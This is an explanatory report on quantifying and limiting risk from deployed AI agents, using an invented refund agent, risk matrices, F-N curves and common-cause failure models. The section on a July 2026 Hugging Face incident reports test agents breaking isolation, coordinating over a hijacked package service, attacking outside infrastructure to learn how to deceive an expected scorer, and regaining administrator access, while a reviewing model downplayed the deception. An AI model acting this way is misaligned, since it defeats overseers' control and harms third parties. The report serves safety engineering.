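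The same limits apply to the refund agent. Code can stop it from paying £201, but can't stop it from falsely telling a customer that a refund is on its way. Hong and colleagues would use a second model to catch such errors and accept that some will remain.

### When the guard and the agent fail together

A guard greatly reduces risk only if it doesn't tend to fail on the same cases as the agent. The chance of a disclosure in any conversation is

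P(disclosure) = P(agent requests the wrong record) × P(guard misses it, given that the agent requested it)

The second term can be much higher than the guard's miss rate on requests that testers choose at random. Suppose the guard compares the customer's name and postcode with those on the record. In tests with randomly chosen pairs of customers, it misses 1 in 10,000. But the agent doesn't confuse customers at random. If 50 of its 1,000 wrong attempts a year involve a father and son with the same name and address, the guard will miss all 50. The retailer will then have about one disclosure a week, rather than the one in ten years it expected from the tests.

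The guard should therefore use information that does not come from the agent. In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the agent supplied extra information that the guard needed to check 6 of the 16 airline tools, such as a customer number to compare with the ticket's owner. An agent that has confused two John Smiths could supply the wrong man's number along with his ticket, and the two would match. Taking the number from the customer's login avoids this.

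Some common causes of failure would remain. If a faulty update merged the two men's accounts, the login and the record would match and the guard would let the request through. A fraudster could also look for gaps that accidental errors rarely expose. The retailer should test the guard on the agent's own past mistakes as well as on invented ones, and separately test what happens when the customer database is wrong.

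### Standards for AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, connects AI with IEC 61508. According to Adelard, it covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. The refund agent with its coded guard resembles the second case. The report also sorts AI technology into three classes: technology for which existing safety standards are sufficient, technology for which additional methods can fill the gaps, and technology for which no known methods are enough. A large language model probably belongs in the third class. ISO and IEC have since worked on the TS 22440 series, which is meant to add requirements.

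ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers AI in road vehicles, deals with random hardware errors, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies". The third category is useful for language models because a model can run exactly as its developers built it and still give an inadequate answer.

Aviation regulators have been cautious about machine learning. In a 2024 concept paper, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, anticipated limits on its use in components at Levels A and B. In November 2025, EASA opened consultation on its first detailed regulatory proposal on AI. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE drafted ARP6983, a development process for aviation products that use machine learning. The process focuses on models that finish learning before they enter service, and careful management of training data is central to it. A retailer that rents a language model from another company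 seldom sees that data. Adelard raises the same problem for pre-trained models in general and adds that they may contain accidental or deliberate backdoors.

Al-Refai and colleagues call for a cross-industry assurance framework for AI agents, based on the graded certification used in aviation and automotive engineering. But new grades would not help much until somebody establishes what evidence could qualify a model for the higher ones.

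Adelard recommends that the nuclear industry first develop assurance methods for AI with limited control, such as a system that sets the flow through one pipe. It sees a role for fully autonomous AI, which plans its own sequences of actions, only where every possible behaviour is safe, as with a robot confined to an enclosed space. The refund agent plans its own tool calls, so it is closer to fully autonomous AI. The retailer can reduce the agent's control by removing tools it rarely needs and putting a guard in front of each tool that pays out money or opens a record.

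## Severity-likelihood matrices and their errors

Using a risk matrix takes much less preparation than setting a safety integrity level, which requires a numerical target and people who know the standard. The matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and the colour of each cell shows whether a company may accept the risks in it.

### How to build and read a matrix

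van Veen (2014), in *Is it safe enough?*, describes a three-by-three matrix for railways. Its severity rows cover damage up to €50,000, from €50,000 to €150,000, and above €150,000, with equivalent levels of injury and environmental harm. Its likelihood columns are "unlikely", "sometimes" and "frequent". The railway accepts risks in green cells and rejects those in red ones. For yellow cells it considers further precautions, often using ALARP. The top severity row includes both severe injury and death, so an accident that kills one person gets the same rating as one that kills a hundred.

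With larger matrices, analysts often number the severity and likelihood categories and multiply the two numbers to get a score. The 25 cells of a five-by-five grid produce only 14 different scores, ranging from 1 to 25.

A matrix lets an approval board compare a privacy breach and a payment error on one page, without reading the analysis behind either. Pickering reports in *Risk matrices* that organisations also use matrices to justify proposals and to show that a control has reduced residual risk. According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), people recommend them particularly when there is little or no data. A company about to release its first agent is usually in that position.

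### Matrices in guidance for AI

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Singapore launched guidance for companies that deploy AI agents, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes as the first of its kind. The guidance, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact. It lists five factors that affect impact: how much error the task tolerates, whether the agent can reach sensitive data, whether it can reach external systems, how much it can change, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. It lists three that affect likelihood: the agent's autonomy, the task's complexity, and exposure to external systems. In May, IMDA added two more likelihood factors: whether an outside party provides the agent and how complex the whole system is.

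These factors describe the two axes of a matrix, but IMDA attaches no scales or colours to them. Each company decides whether its residual risk is tolerable, so two retailers with identical agents could reach opposite decisions. The factors also apply to a use case as a whole, but the refund agent can fail in three quite different ways.

Access to external systems rightly appears on both lists. An agent with web access can leak data to outsiders, which raises the impact, and can read malicious instructions, which raises the likelihood. But on a five-by-five grid, this one design decision could raise a score from 9 (3 × 3) to 16 (4 × 4).

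IMDA describes how the software company Dayos scored each type of IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests by itself, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. None of the three criteria covers how often the agent makes mistakes. Password resets are also only partly reversible, because the company can undo the reset but cannot recover whatever an impostor copied in the meantime.

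The EU's Code of Practice for the most capable models also allows matrices. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives two examples of risk estimates in matrix form. The first combines words, such as "unlikely" and "high". The second combines a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. The second is much more useful, because a reader can calculate from it how large the loss might be, but the Code does not recommend one over the other. With either format, the developer's acceptance criteria for the main risks are still based on capability tiers.

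### The refund agent on a five-by-five grid

Suppose the retailer rates the refund agent's failures on the following scales, whose boundaries are all invented. Each category includes its lower limit but not its upper one.

| Category | Likelihood: events a year | Severity: loss per event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.1 | Below £100 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1 | £100 to £1,000 |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | £1,000 to £10,000 |
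| 4 | 10 to 100 | £10,000 to £100,000 |
| 5 | 100 or more | £100,000 or more |

The retailer colours scores up to 5 green, from 6 to 12 yellow, and 15 or more red.

| Invented figures | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds: 5,000 a year at £40 | 5 | 1 | 5, green | £200,000 |
| Disclosures: 10 a year at £5,000 | 4 | 3 | 12, yellow | £50,000 |
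| Faulty update: once in 50 years at £1 million | 1 | 5 | 5, green | £20,000 |

The risks with the largest and smallest expected losses get the same score, and the one in the middle ranks first. A board that followed the colours would accept the mistaken refunds and try to reduce the disclosures, even though the refunds cost four times as much. The board may have good reason to deal with disclosures first, since customers bear the harm, but the score does not reflect this. The disclosures would still score 12 if the retailer bore the whole loss.

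Two features of the grid cause the error. The top likelihood category has no upper limit, so 5,000 wrong refunds a year get the same rating as 100. The category numbers are also ordinal, meaning they show order but not distance. Multiplying them gives higher scores to risks in the middle of both scales than to risks at the top of one and the bottom of the other, because 4 × 3 is much larger than 5 × 1.

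The scores are just as misleading about improvements. The identity check from the ALARP example cuts disclosures from ten a year to one, which lowers their score from 12 to 9. Preventing a single disclosure would also lower it to 9, because nine a year falls in the same category as one. Halving the wrong refunds would save £100,000 a year without changing their score. As with the aviation targets, relabelling can make the risk look smaller. If the ten disclosures were listed under two causes with five each, each cause would score only 9.

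### Cox's results

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks. They can give very different risks the same rating and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Cox also noted that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions, even though national and international standards had encouraged their use.

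A risk matrix can rank risks worse than chance. Suppose a two-by-two matrix has likelihood and severity scales that run from 0 to 1 and divide at 0.5. Risks that are low on both scales are green, and risks that are high on only one are yellow. Suppose also that likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, so that more frequent failures do less damage. A risk with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 is green, with an expected loss of 0.14. A risk with likelihood 0.65 and severity 0.1 is yellow, although its expected loss is only 0.065. Under these assumptions, the matrix puts every pair of one green and one yellow risk in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would get half of them right on average.

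Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's paper, points out that this pattern is quite common because many situations combine frequent small losses with rare large ones. The refund agent's three failures fit the pattern exactly.

Cox then worked out what a matrix needs for its colours to make sense. Eight to Late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) summarises his three conditions:

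- Weak consistency: every red risk is larger than every green risk.
- Betweenness: a small change in likelihood or severity never moves a risk directly from green to red.
- Consistent colouring: as far as possible, risks of the same size have the same colour. It cannot hold exactly, because risks of equal size lie along a curve that cuts across the rectangular cells.

The retailer's grid fails the first condition. A failure that costs £100,000 once a year scores 15 and is red, but the wrong refunds, which are green, cost twice as much. Capping the top categories at 1,000 events and £1 million would solve this, because every green risk would then be below £100,000 and every red one at or above it. But the wrong refunds and the faulty update would no longer fit on the grid and would need new categories.

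Even with those limits, the colours show for certain which of two risks is greater only if one is green and the other red. If risks were spread evenly over the 25 cells, about 19% of pairs would meet this condition.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox proves that under weak consistency a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. Risk increases along the shared edge, so a green risk near the edge's upper end would be larger than a red risk near its lower end. A red cell also cannot lie in the lowest category of either scale. Those categories extend down to zero, so the cell would contain risks close to zero, which are smaller than some risks in the green corner.

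The faulty update therefore cannot be rated red on any matrix that meets the conditions, unless the retailer splits its lowest likelihood category. A stricter limit on large losses thus has to come from a separate rule.

Matrices used in practice have often failed to meet these conditions. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, described a review of oil and gas papers which found that most had coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. The review also found no scientific method for choosing the category ranges. Many engineers used the ranges in their company's guidance.

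### How people choose a cell

These errors can occur even when everyone agrees on the facts, but in practice people also disagree about where a risk belongs in the matrix. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested how members of the public read verbal labels such as "very likely" in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Readers consistently took the labels to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Ball and Watt (2013) studied ratings of hazards in leisure activities and travel, and found that assessors could give the same hazard very different ratings, even after lengthy reflection.

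Agents add another source of disagreement because they handle so many cases. The refund agent makes ten disclosures a year. One assessor may call such a disclosure "very unlikely" because it happens once in 100,000 conversations, while another may call it "frequent" because it happens nearly every month.

Van Veen warns that the same risk may be red in one company's matrix and yellow in another's because each company sets its own boundaries between the colours. A company should therefore set these boundaries, like any other criterion, before it rates the agent.

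### The defence of matrices

Talbot (2018), a practitioner, accepts that matrices have many limitations but argues that they keep workshops on track, direct decision-makers to the highest priorities, and promote discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. Talbot also objects that critics examine poorly defined matrices in isolation from the inputs that people use in practice.

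The objection has some force against calculations that use random risks, because real risks are not random and a workshop can overrule a strange result. Somebody would probably notice that a £200,000 loss had been rated green. But better inputs would not have prevented that rating, since the refund agent's ratings came from exact figures. The workshop could notice the problem only because somebody knew those figures, and people often choose a matrix because they don't have them.

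The case for using a matrix to guide discussion is stronger. Suppose the retailer lists 40 possible failures before release and has data on none of them. A matrix can separate a misspelled greeting from an email that sends the whole customer database to a stranger, without precise estimates. If two assessors place "the agent promises a refund it never pays" in opposite corners, they may discover that one was thinking of a late payment and the other of a customer who misses her rent. The resulting description of the hazard is more useful than an average of their scores.

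Severity-likelihood matrices are useful for a first sort of an agent's risks, if assessors write down the reasons for each rating, but having no cell worse than yellow is not enough reason to release the agent.

### Comparing the repairs

The simplest fix is to give every label a numerical range, including the unit of exposure. Assessors may still disagree, but they will be estimating the same quantity. However, the retailer's grid already has such ranges and still ranks its risks in the wrong order.

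A calibrated scale uses equal ratios between categories. The retailer's boundaries mostly rise by factors of ten, so the category numbers work like exponents, and the retailer should add them instead of multiplying. It should also close the open-ended categories by starting the scales at 0.01 events and £10 and adding a sixth category to each. Wrong refunds then score 6 + 1, disclosures 4 + 3, and the faulty update 1 + 6. All three score 7, which means an expected loss between £10,000 and £1 million. This removes the false order, but the board can't use the scores to choose between them.

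Narrower categories can separate the risks. The table below shows the result of using categories that each span a factor of roughly three instead of ten, along with direct estimates of yearly loss. The ranges for wrong refunds and disclosures allow for chance variation in one year's count, and the range for the faulty update assumes that engineers expect one every 10 to 200 years.

| Method (invented figures) | Wrong refunds | Disclosures | Faulty update | Remaining fault |
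|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated ranges, scores multiplied | 5 | 12 | 5 | Wrong order |
| Closed scales in steps of ten, scores added | 7 | 7 | 7 | No order |
| Closed scales in steps of about three, scores added | 13 | 12 | 11 | Needs 120 cells; neighbouring scores overlap |
| Direct estimate of yearly loss | £194,000–£206,000 | £24,000–£92,000 | £5,000–£100,000 | Needs data and a price for each harm |

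The narrower categories rank the risks correctly, but assessors have to know each risk's likelihood and severity to within a factor of about three. With that much information, they could multiply the two directly instead of using a matrix.

Direct estimates show that wrong refunds cost the most, but it is not yet clear whether disclosures or faulty updates come second. A score would hide that uncertainty, as Ziosi and colleagues warn, and so would a single figure of £20,000 for the faulty update. Ziosi and colleagues also doubt that harms such as discrimination can be clearly estimated, so a company may have to describe these harms in words and judge them separately.

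Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk management software, recommends spending less time on whether a likelihood is 3 or 4 and more on mapping how accidents could happen and whether the critical controls work. This is good advice for the faulty update, because the retailer can plant faults to test its check on updates long before a real fault occurs. But to divide a budget between that check and the identity check, the retailer still needs estimates of what each would save, with ranges wide enough to reflect how little it knows.

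## Large correlated failures and F-N curves

Chemical plants, dams and offshore platforms need a stricter limit on large accidents than a risk matrix can provide. That limit is often a line on an F-N curve.

### How to read the curve

An F-N curve shows how many times a year a system harms N or more people in a single event. To draw one, an analyst estimates the frequency and the number of victims of each possible event, then adds up the frequencies:

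F(N) = total yearly frequency of all events that harm N or more people

The curve can only fall or stay level as N grows. Both axes are logarithmic because frequencies and numbers of victims can each span many powers of ten. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of a university textbook, notes that a risk matrix generally does not add events together in this way.

For the invented refund agent, N can be the number of customer accounts affected. The 5,000 wrong refunds and 10 disclosures a year affect one account each, so F(1) is just over 5,010 a year. The faulty update affects 50,000 accounts and has a frequency of 0.02 a year, so the curve is flat at 0.02 from two accounts to 50,000 and zero above that.

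A criterion line sets a ceiling for the curve:

F(N) ≤ C ÷ N^α

C is the highest tolerable frequency of events with at least one victim, and α determines how quickly the tolerable frequency falls as the number of victims rises. On logarithmic axes, the limit is a straight line with slope −α. With slope −1, which TU Delft calls risk neutral, an event with ten times as many victims must be ten times rarer. With slope −2, which it calls risk averse, the event must be a hundred times rarer.

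### The lines in use

Britain's limit for a major industrial site is one accident with 50 or more deaths in 5,000 years, which is a single point on an F-N graph rather than a line. HSE derived it from Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk from a group of industrial installations just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so a company that applied it to AI agents would need to explain why it fits.

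According to Knochenhauer and colleagues, operators on the Norwegian continental shelf have used the line F(N) = 1/(100N) to protect the public. It has slope −1 and happens to pass through the British point. The Dutch line for industrial sites has slope −2 and starts ten times lower, with C = 0.001.

| Deaths in one event | Norwegian offshore line (slope −1) | Dutch line (slope −2) |
|---|---|---|
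| 1 or more | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 1,000 years |
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 years | 1 in 2.5 million years |

The Dutch line is a guide value without hard legal force, according to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet* from NIPV, the Dutch institute for public safety. According to TU Delft, authorities had to justify any breach of the line and explain why a risk below it was acceptable. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020) reports that the Netherlands' new Environment Act no longer prescribes the calculated curve, although it does not remove societal risk from the law altogether.

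### The refund agent against two lines

Suppose the retailer anchors its line at 10,000 one-account events a year, the number of wrong refunds its staff would make. At 50,000 accounts, the two slopes allow very different frequencies:

Slope −1: 10,000 ÷ 50,000 = 0.2 events a year, or one in 5 years

Slope −2: 10,000 ÷ 50,000² = 0.000004 events a year, or one in 250,000 years

The retailer expects the faulty update 0.02 times a year. That is a tenth of the frequency allowed by a limit line with slope −1, but 5,000 times the frequency allowed by one with slope −2.

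The slope matters so much because the anchor point is far from the event. Two lines that start from the same point at N = 1 differ by a factor of 50,000 at 50,000 accounts. HSE largely avoided this problem by placing its point at 50 deaths, in the range of accidents it was worried about. The retailer could likewise anchor its line at a bulk failure it knows it could handle, such as 1,000 accounts once in ten years. The limits at 50,000 accounts would then be 0.002 and 0.00004 a year, and the update would fail with either slope.

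### Should large events count for more?

TU Delft attributes the steeper slope to public aversion, because people may regard 1,000 deaths in one explosion as worse than 1,000 separate deaths in traffic. Public feeling alone is a weak reason to spend more on protecting one victim than another. A customer whose account is corrupted loses £20 whether or not the failure also affects 49,999 others.

A better reason is that large events can make each victim's harm worse. Suppose the retailer can repair 500 accounts a day. It repairs a single corrupted account within a day, but 50,000 take 100 days, and the average customer waits 50 days, for a total of 2.5 million customer-days. Once the repair team has more than a day's work, doubling the number of accounts doubles both the number of people waiting and the average wait. Total waiting therefore grows with the square of N, and a line with slope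 −2 fits that kind of harm well.

The case for the steeper line depends on how the retailer repairs the damage. If it can restore every account from a backup at once, 50,000 customers wait little longer than one would, and most of that case disappears. However, a backup can't undo the disclosure of 50,000 customers' data, and the retailer might not survive the resulting claims.

Dutch flood engineers have also expressed aversion to large accidents without using a line on an F-N curve. They add three standard deviations to the expected number of deaths a year. If we count harmed accounts instead of deaths, the refund agent's single-account failures come to about 5,200 a year on this measure. The faulty update comes to about 22,000, even though it harms only 1,000 accounts a year on average. Its standard deviation is large because nearly every year has no faulty update and a few years have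 50,000 harmed accounts.

### When a line gives inconsistent verdicts

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that these lines can produce unreasonable conclusions and are also inconsistent. A line judges a system only by the point where its curve is highest relative to the ceiling:

v = the largest value of F(N) ÷ C(N)

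The system passes if v is 1 or less, and the rest of the curve has no effect on the verdict. Suppose the line allows 1/N accidents a year that kill N or more people. One plant has only one type of accident, which kills 100 people and happens 0.011 times a year. The plant exceeds the line by 10% and fails, though it averages 1.1 deaths a year. A second plant has no accidents that kill more than 100 people, and its curve stays 1% below the line for every N up to 100. It passes, though it averages about 5.1 deaths a year.

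The inconsistency appears when an assessor combines systems. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give the example of one system that kills 10 people 0.1 times a year and another that kills 100 people 0.01 times a year. Each system is exactly at the limit set by the line 1 ÷ N. The limit for the two together is 2 ÷ N, and a consistent rule would put the pair exactly at that limit too, but v falls to 0.55.

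A company with two failing agents could exploit this by calling them one system to get both approved. If both accidents were 50% more frequent, each system would fail separately, but the pair would pass, with v at about 0.83.

Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, or average harm. An assessor gives each size of event a harm score, multiplies it by the event's frequency and adds up the results. If the retailer uses customer-days of waiting as the score, the faulty update contributes 50,000 a year. The 5,010 single-account failures contribute at most 5,010 if the retailer repairs each within a day. Combining two agents adds their totals, so relabelling them doesn't change the overall total. Somebody still has to choose the scores, which involves much the same judgement as choosing a slope.

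HSE accepts that the method has drawbacks but considers it "a helpful tool if used sensibly". A line helps find a bulk failure that an average would hide. The retailer should choose between designs by expected harm, giving large events extra weight where it can explain why they do more damage.

### Why agents fail together

A hundred copies of the refund agent have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), prompt, tools and updates. If one copy misreads the refund policy, the others are likely to misread it in the same place, whereas employees who learn the policy from the same manual will misread it in different places. The agent handles about 114 conversations an hour. If someone introduces a mistake into the prompt on Friday evening and nobody notices for 60 hours, it will be present in about 6,800 conversations. A fraudster who finds one gap can also use it against every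 copy.

Different companies can also share a model. According to TU Delft, the Dutch value of C comes from dividing a national limit among 1,000 independent sites. A thousand retailers that rent the same model are not independent, because a fault in the vendor's update could affect all of them on the same morning. The vendor therefore needs its own F-N curve.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and their simplest way to calculate its effect is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a cause that disables all the components together. If each of two components fails with probability *q*, then

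P(both fail) ≈ β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

Only the second term becomes much smaller when a designer adds more components.

This matters for the check on staged updates in the aviation example. That check misses one fault in 100, which leaves a bulk failure once in 5,000 years, but the limit on the steeper line anchored at 10,000 events is once in 250,000 years. Adding a second check with the same miss rate would reduce the frequency to once in 500,000 years if the checks were independent. If a tenth of their misses had a common cause, the frequency would fall only to about once in 46,000 years, which is still above the limit.

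| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Two checks both miss | Three checks all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

At β = 10%, a third check adds almost nothing. Money is then better spent on making the second check different from the first.

The retailer can measure the overlap by planting faults, but it needs many of them. With 300 planted faults, each check would miss about three, too few to show whether the checks miss the same ones. With 10,000, each check would miss about 100. Independent checks would share about one of those misses, while checks with β at 10% would share about 11. The overlap may be larger for faults that nobody thought to plant.

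### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

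The agents shared several things that could make them fail together. About 95% of those in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They used the same internal service for installing software packages, which they turned into a message board and then into a route to the internet. They also worked on the same set of 898 tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as one that a model had solved.

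The agents even shared a mistaken belief. They had worked out how to produce the answer to any task, but they thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. METR understands that OpenAI never built that check. Hundreds of agents worked to deceive it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

Of 533 agents already active on the board before the attack, more than 90% soon joined in. An assessor who counted failures per agent would record about 700 in tens of thousands of runs and might treat them as separate events. It makes more sense to count one event involving 700 agents. Running the agents separately gave little protection, although the figure of 700 does not belong on the horizontal axis of an F-N curve, which counts victims.

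The beta-factor model also leaves out communication. An agent that finds a working password or technique could post it for the others. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding an exposed password. If 700 agents share what they find, there is about an even chance that at least one will find a password and all of them will have it.

OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, and it describes the incident as an outlier. In later tests, its production setup and instructions reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. These measures would make such an event much rarer, but every copy would still depend on the same instructions.

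The incident also provides some evidence about using one model to check another. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent description, and the reviewing model did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the concern. METR did not measure how often this happened. However, OpenAI's preliminary tests found that its usual reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. A related model can be a useful check, but its misses are unlikely to be independent.

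### Measures that shorten the tail

The first stage of the retailer's rollout covers 1,000 accounts, which is too many for the steeper line. With slope −2 and the original anchor, the limit for a 1,000-account failure is once in 100 years, so a faulty update every 50 years still exceeds it. A stage of 700 accounts would meet the limit. The stage must also last long enough for faults to appear. If an error shows up only in month-end statements, a check after an hour will miss it.

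A cap on total actions works even when nobody has identified the fault. The refund agent's existing limits apply to each refund and each customer. With 500,000 customers and a limit of £500 per customer, the agent could pay out £250 million in 30 days. Suppose the agent normally pays £5,000 an hour and the retailer caps all copies combined at £20,000 an hour. A fault that runs unnoticed for ten hours overnight can then cost at most £200,000. The cap will also block some genuine refunds after Christmas, and staff will have to approve those above it. The cap should be in a payment system that the agents cannot change. In the July incident, agents gained administrator access to the service that OpenAI used to restrict them.

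The retailer could also divide its customers between two different models and update them on different days. If each model has a faulty update once in 50 years, the retailer will have twice as many bulk failures, each half as large. The average number of corrupted accounts stays at 1,000 a year, but expected waiting halves to 25,000 customer-days because each repair queue is shorter. Some of this benefit disappears if the fault is in a shared prompt, tool or database. Both OpenAI models used the same message board, and copies of both joined the attack. Two models also need two sets of tests, and each handles only half the conversations, so the retailer has less data for estimating each model's failure rate.

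A fleet-wide stop limits failures that get past the other measures, but only if someone uses it. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced a security alert to agents using the package service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents found a new way to communicate the next day. OpenAI stopped the tests only after another alert on 19 July. It reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, then found one more version running on 29 July.

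The retailer should therefore decide beforehand what triggers a stop, who may order it, and where every copy of the agent runs. The stop should end the agent's conversations and revoke its access to payments and accounts. During the July incident, a different model found keys and code left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. A stop would send about 2,700 conversations a day to staff, so managers will hesitate to order one unless they have planned for the extra work. Regular drills would show whether staff can cope and whether the stop still works.

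## Who chooses the risk and who bears it

An F-N curve counts the people an event harms, whether or not they chose the risk. Most people care whether a risk is chosen. A keen skier may object to a factory next door that is far less dangerous than skiing. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much choice matters.

### Starr's factor of a thousand

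Starr assumed that society had already reached acceptable balances of risk and benefit through trial and error, so he used accident records to infer what risks people accept instead of asking them. Researchers call this method revealed preference. Starr estimated the risk of death and the yearly benefit per person for several activities, then drew one curve for voluntary activities and another for involuntary ones. The voluntary curve was roughly 1,000 times higher, and he concluded that the public accepts that much more risk when it chooses the risk. He also found that accepted risk rose with roughly the third power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would justify about eight times the risk.

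Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to the same data and got different results. Starr's involuntary curve had only four points (car travel, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards), and he had assigned no benefit to the last. Without that point, involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, while voluntary risk rose with the power 1.8. If B is the benefit, the ratio between the two is then

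voluntary risk ÷ involuntary risk ∝ B^1.8 ÷ B^6 = B^−4.2

If the ratio is 1,000 at one level of benefit, it falls to about 54 when the benefit doubles and to 1 when the benefit is about five times as large. Otway and Cohen therefore considered any fixed ratio speculative. They also put little trust in their own curves, because moving a single point could change them greatly. For example, Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but they showed that another reasonable method gave about $100.

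Starr claimed less for his analysis than some of his readers did. In a 1970 letter to the biologist Joshua Lederberg, he called it approximate and exploratory, and said he had not tried to establish what society ought to accept.

A company could easily misuse his factor of 1,000 for AI agents. Suppose the retailer limits disclosures to one per 100,000 customers a year, then argues that it can multiply that limit by 1,000 because customers use its refund agent voluntarily. The new limit would allow one disclosure per 100 customers, or 5,000 a year. The agent's million conversations a year would not show that customers accept this risk, because they don't know the disclosure rate and may have no other way to get a refund.

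### Asking people directly

Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people which risks they would accept, rather than inferring this from accidents. The participants were 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. They judged the risks or benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including skiing, vaccinations and nuclear power, and said how much safer each would have to be, or how much riskier it could be, to be acceptable. They also rated the risks on nine characteristics, such as whether people took them voluntarily, could control them, dreaded them or found them new.

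The participants considered most of the existing risks too high. This is a more serious problem for Starr's method than a badly fitted curve, because people may live with a risk for years without finding it acceptable. Existing risks also had little systematic relation to perceived benefits, although the risks participants said they would accept rose with benefit.

The study supports Starr on the direction of the effect. For the same benefit, participants accepted more risk from voluntary activities, but also from activities that were familiar or that people could control. These characteristics tend to occur together, so comparing skiing with nuclear power can't show how much of the difference comes from choice. The nine characteristics mostly reduced to two dimensions, one related to how new and poorly understood a risk was and the other to dread and the likelihood of death.

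A small group of civic-minded volunteers does not represent a country, and people may not behave the way they answer a questionnaire. But almost 40 years later, a more diverse group of Americans ranked the risks in nearly the same order. Dread had more influence than before and depended more on whether a risk was involuntary or uncontrollable.

Customers may distrust an AI agent even when they can choose to avoid it, because it is new, hard for them to understand and almost impossible for them to control. There are good reasons to set stricter limits for imposed risks, but neither study gives a reliable figure for how much stricter they should be. HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, and a company could defend a similar factor more easily than a factor of 1,000.

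### Why a favourable total is not enough

A risk can be worthwhile in total and still be unfair to the person exposed. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. On average, the first option would kill 0.9 people and the second would kill ten. Sending the repairman minimises expected deaths, but Hansson argues that a rational manager could decide against it because it would be unfair to the repairman and infringe his rights.

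Hansson presumes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, then asks what can override that right. Requiring consent from everyone affected would be too strict, because a single resident could then block all driving in a town. Requiring each exposure to benefit the person exposed would have the same result, because a stranger's car journey does not benefit the pedestrians it endangers. But people can exchange risks, as when pedestrians accept the danger from other people's cars and may drive themselves. Similarly, people who live near one factory may use products from a second, whose neighbours use products from the first.

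Such exchanges can still be unfair. A society could give one class all the dangerous jobs and leave that class only slightly better off than it would be outside the society. Hansson therefore requires an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

He calls this proposal preliminary, and it does not settle what counts as a fair share or how broad the system may be. A retailer could excuse any risk it imposed by claiming that everybody benefits from modern commerce. It makes more sense to define the system narrowly enough to check who gains, which for the refund agent means the retailer's own customers.

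### Who is exposed to the refund agent

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts people by whether they are exposed to the risk, benefit from it or make the decision. One person can have several of these roles. The most troubling case is a person who is exposed but neither benefits nor decides.

| Person or group | Who decides on their exposure | What they gain | What they may lose |
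|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer | The retailer | £2 million a year in savings | Wrong refunds, claims and reputation |
| An employee told to use the agent | The retailer | Perhaps less routine work | Blame for errors they failed to catch |
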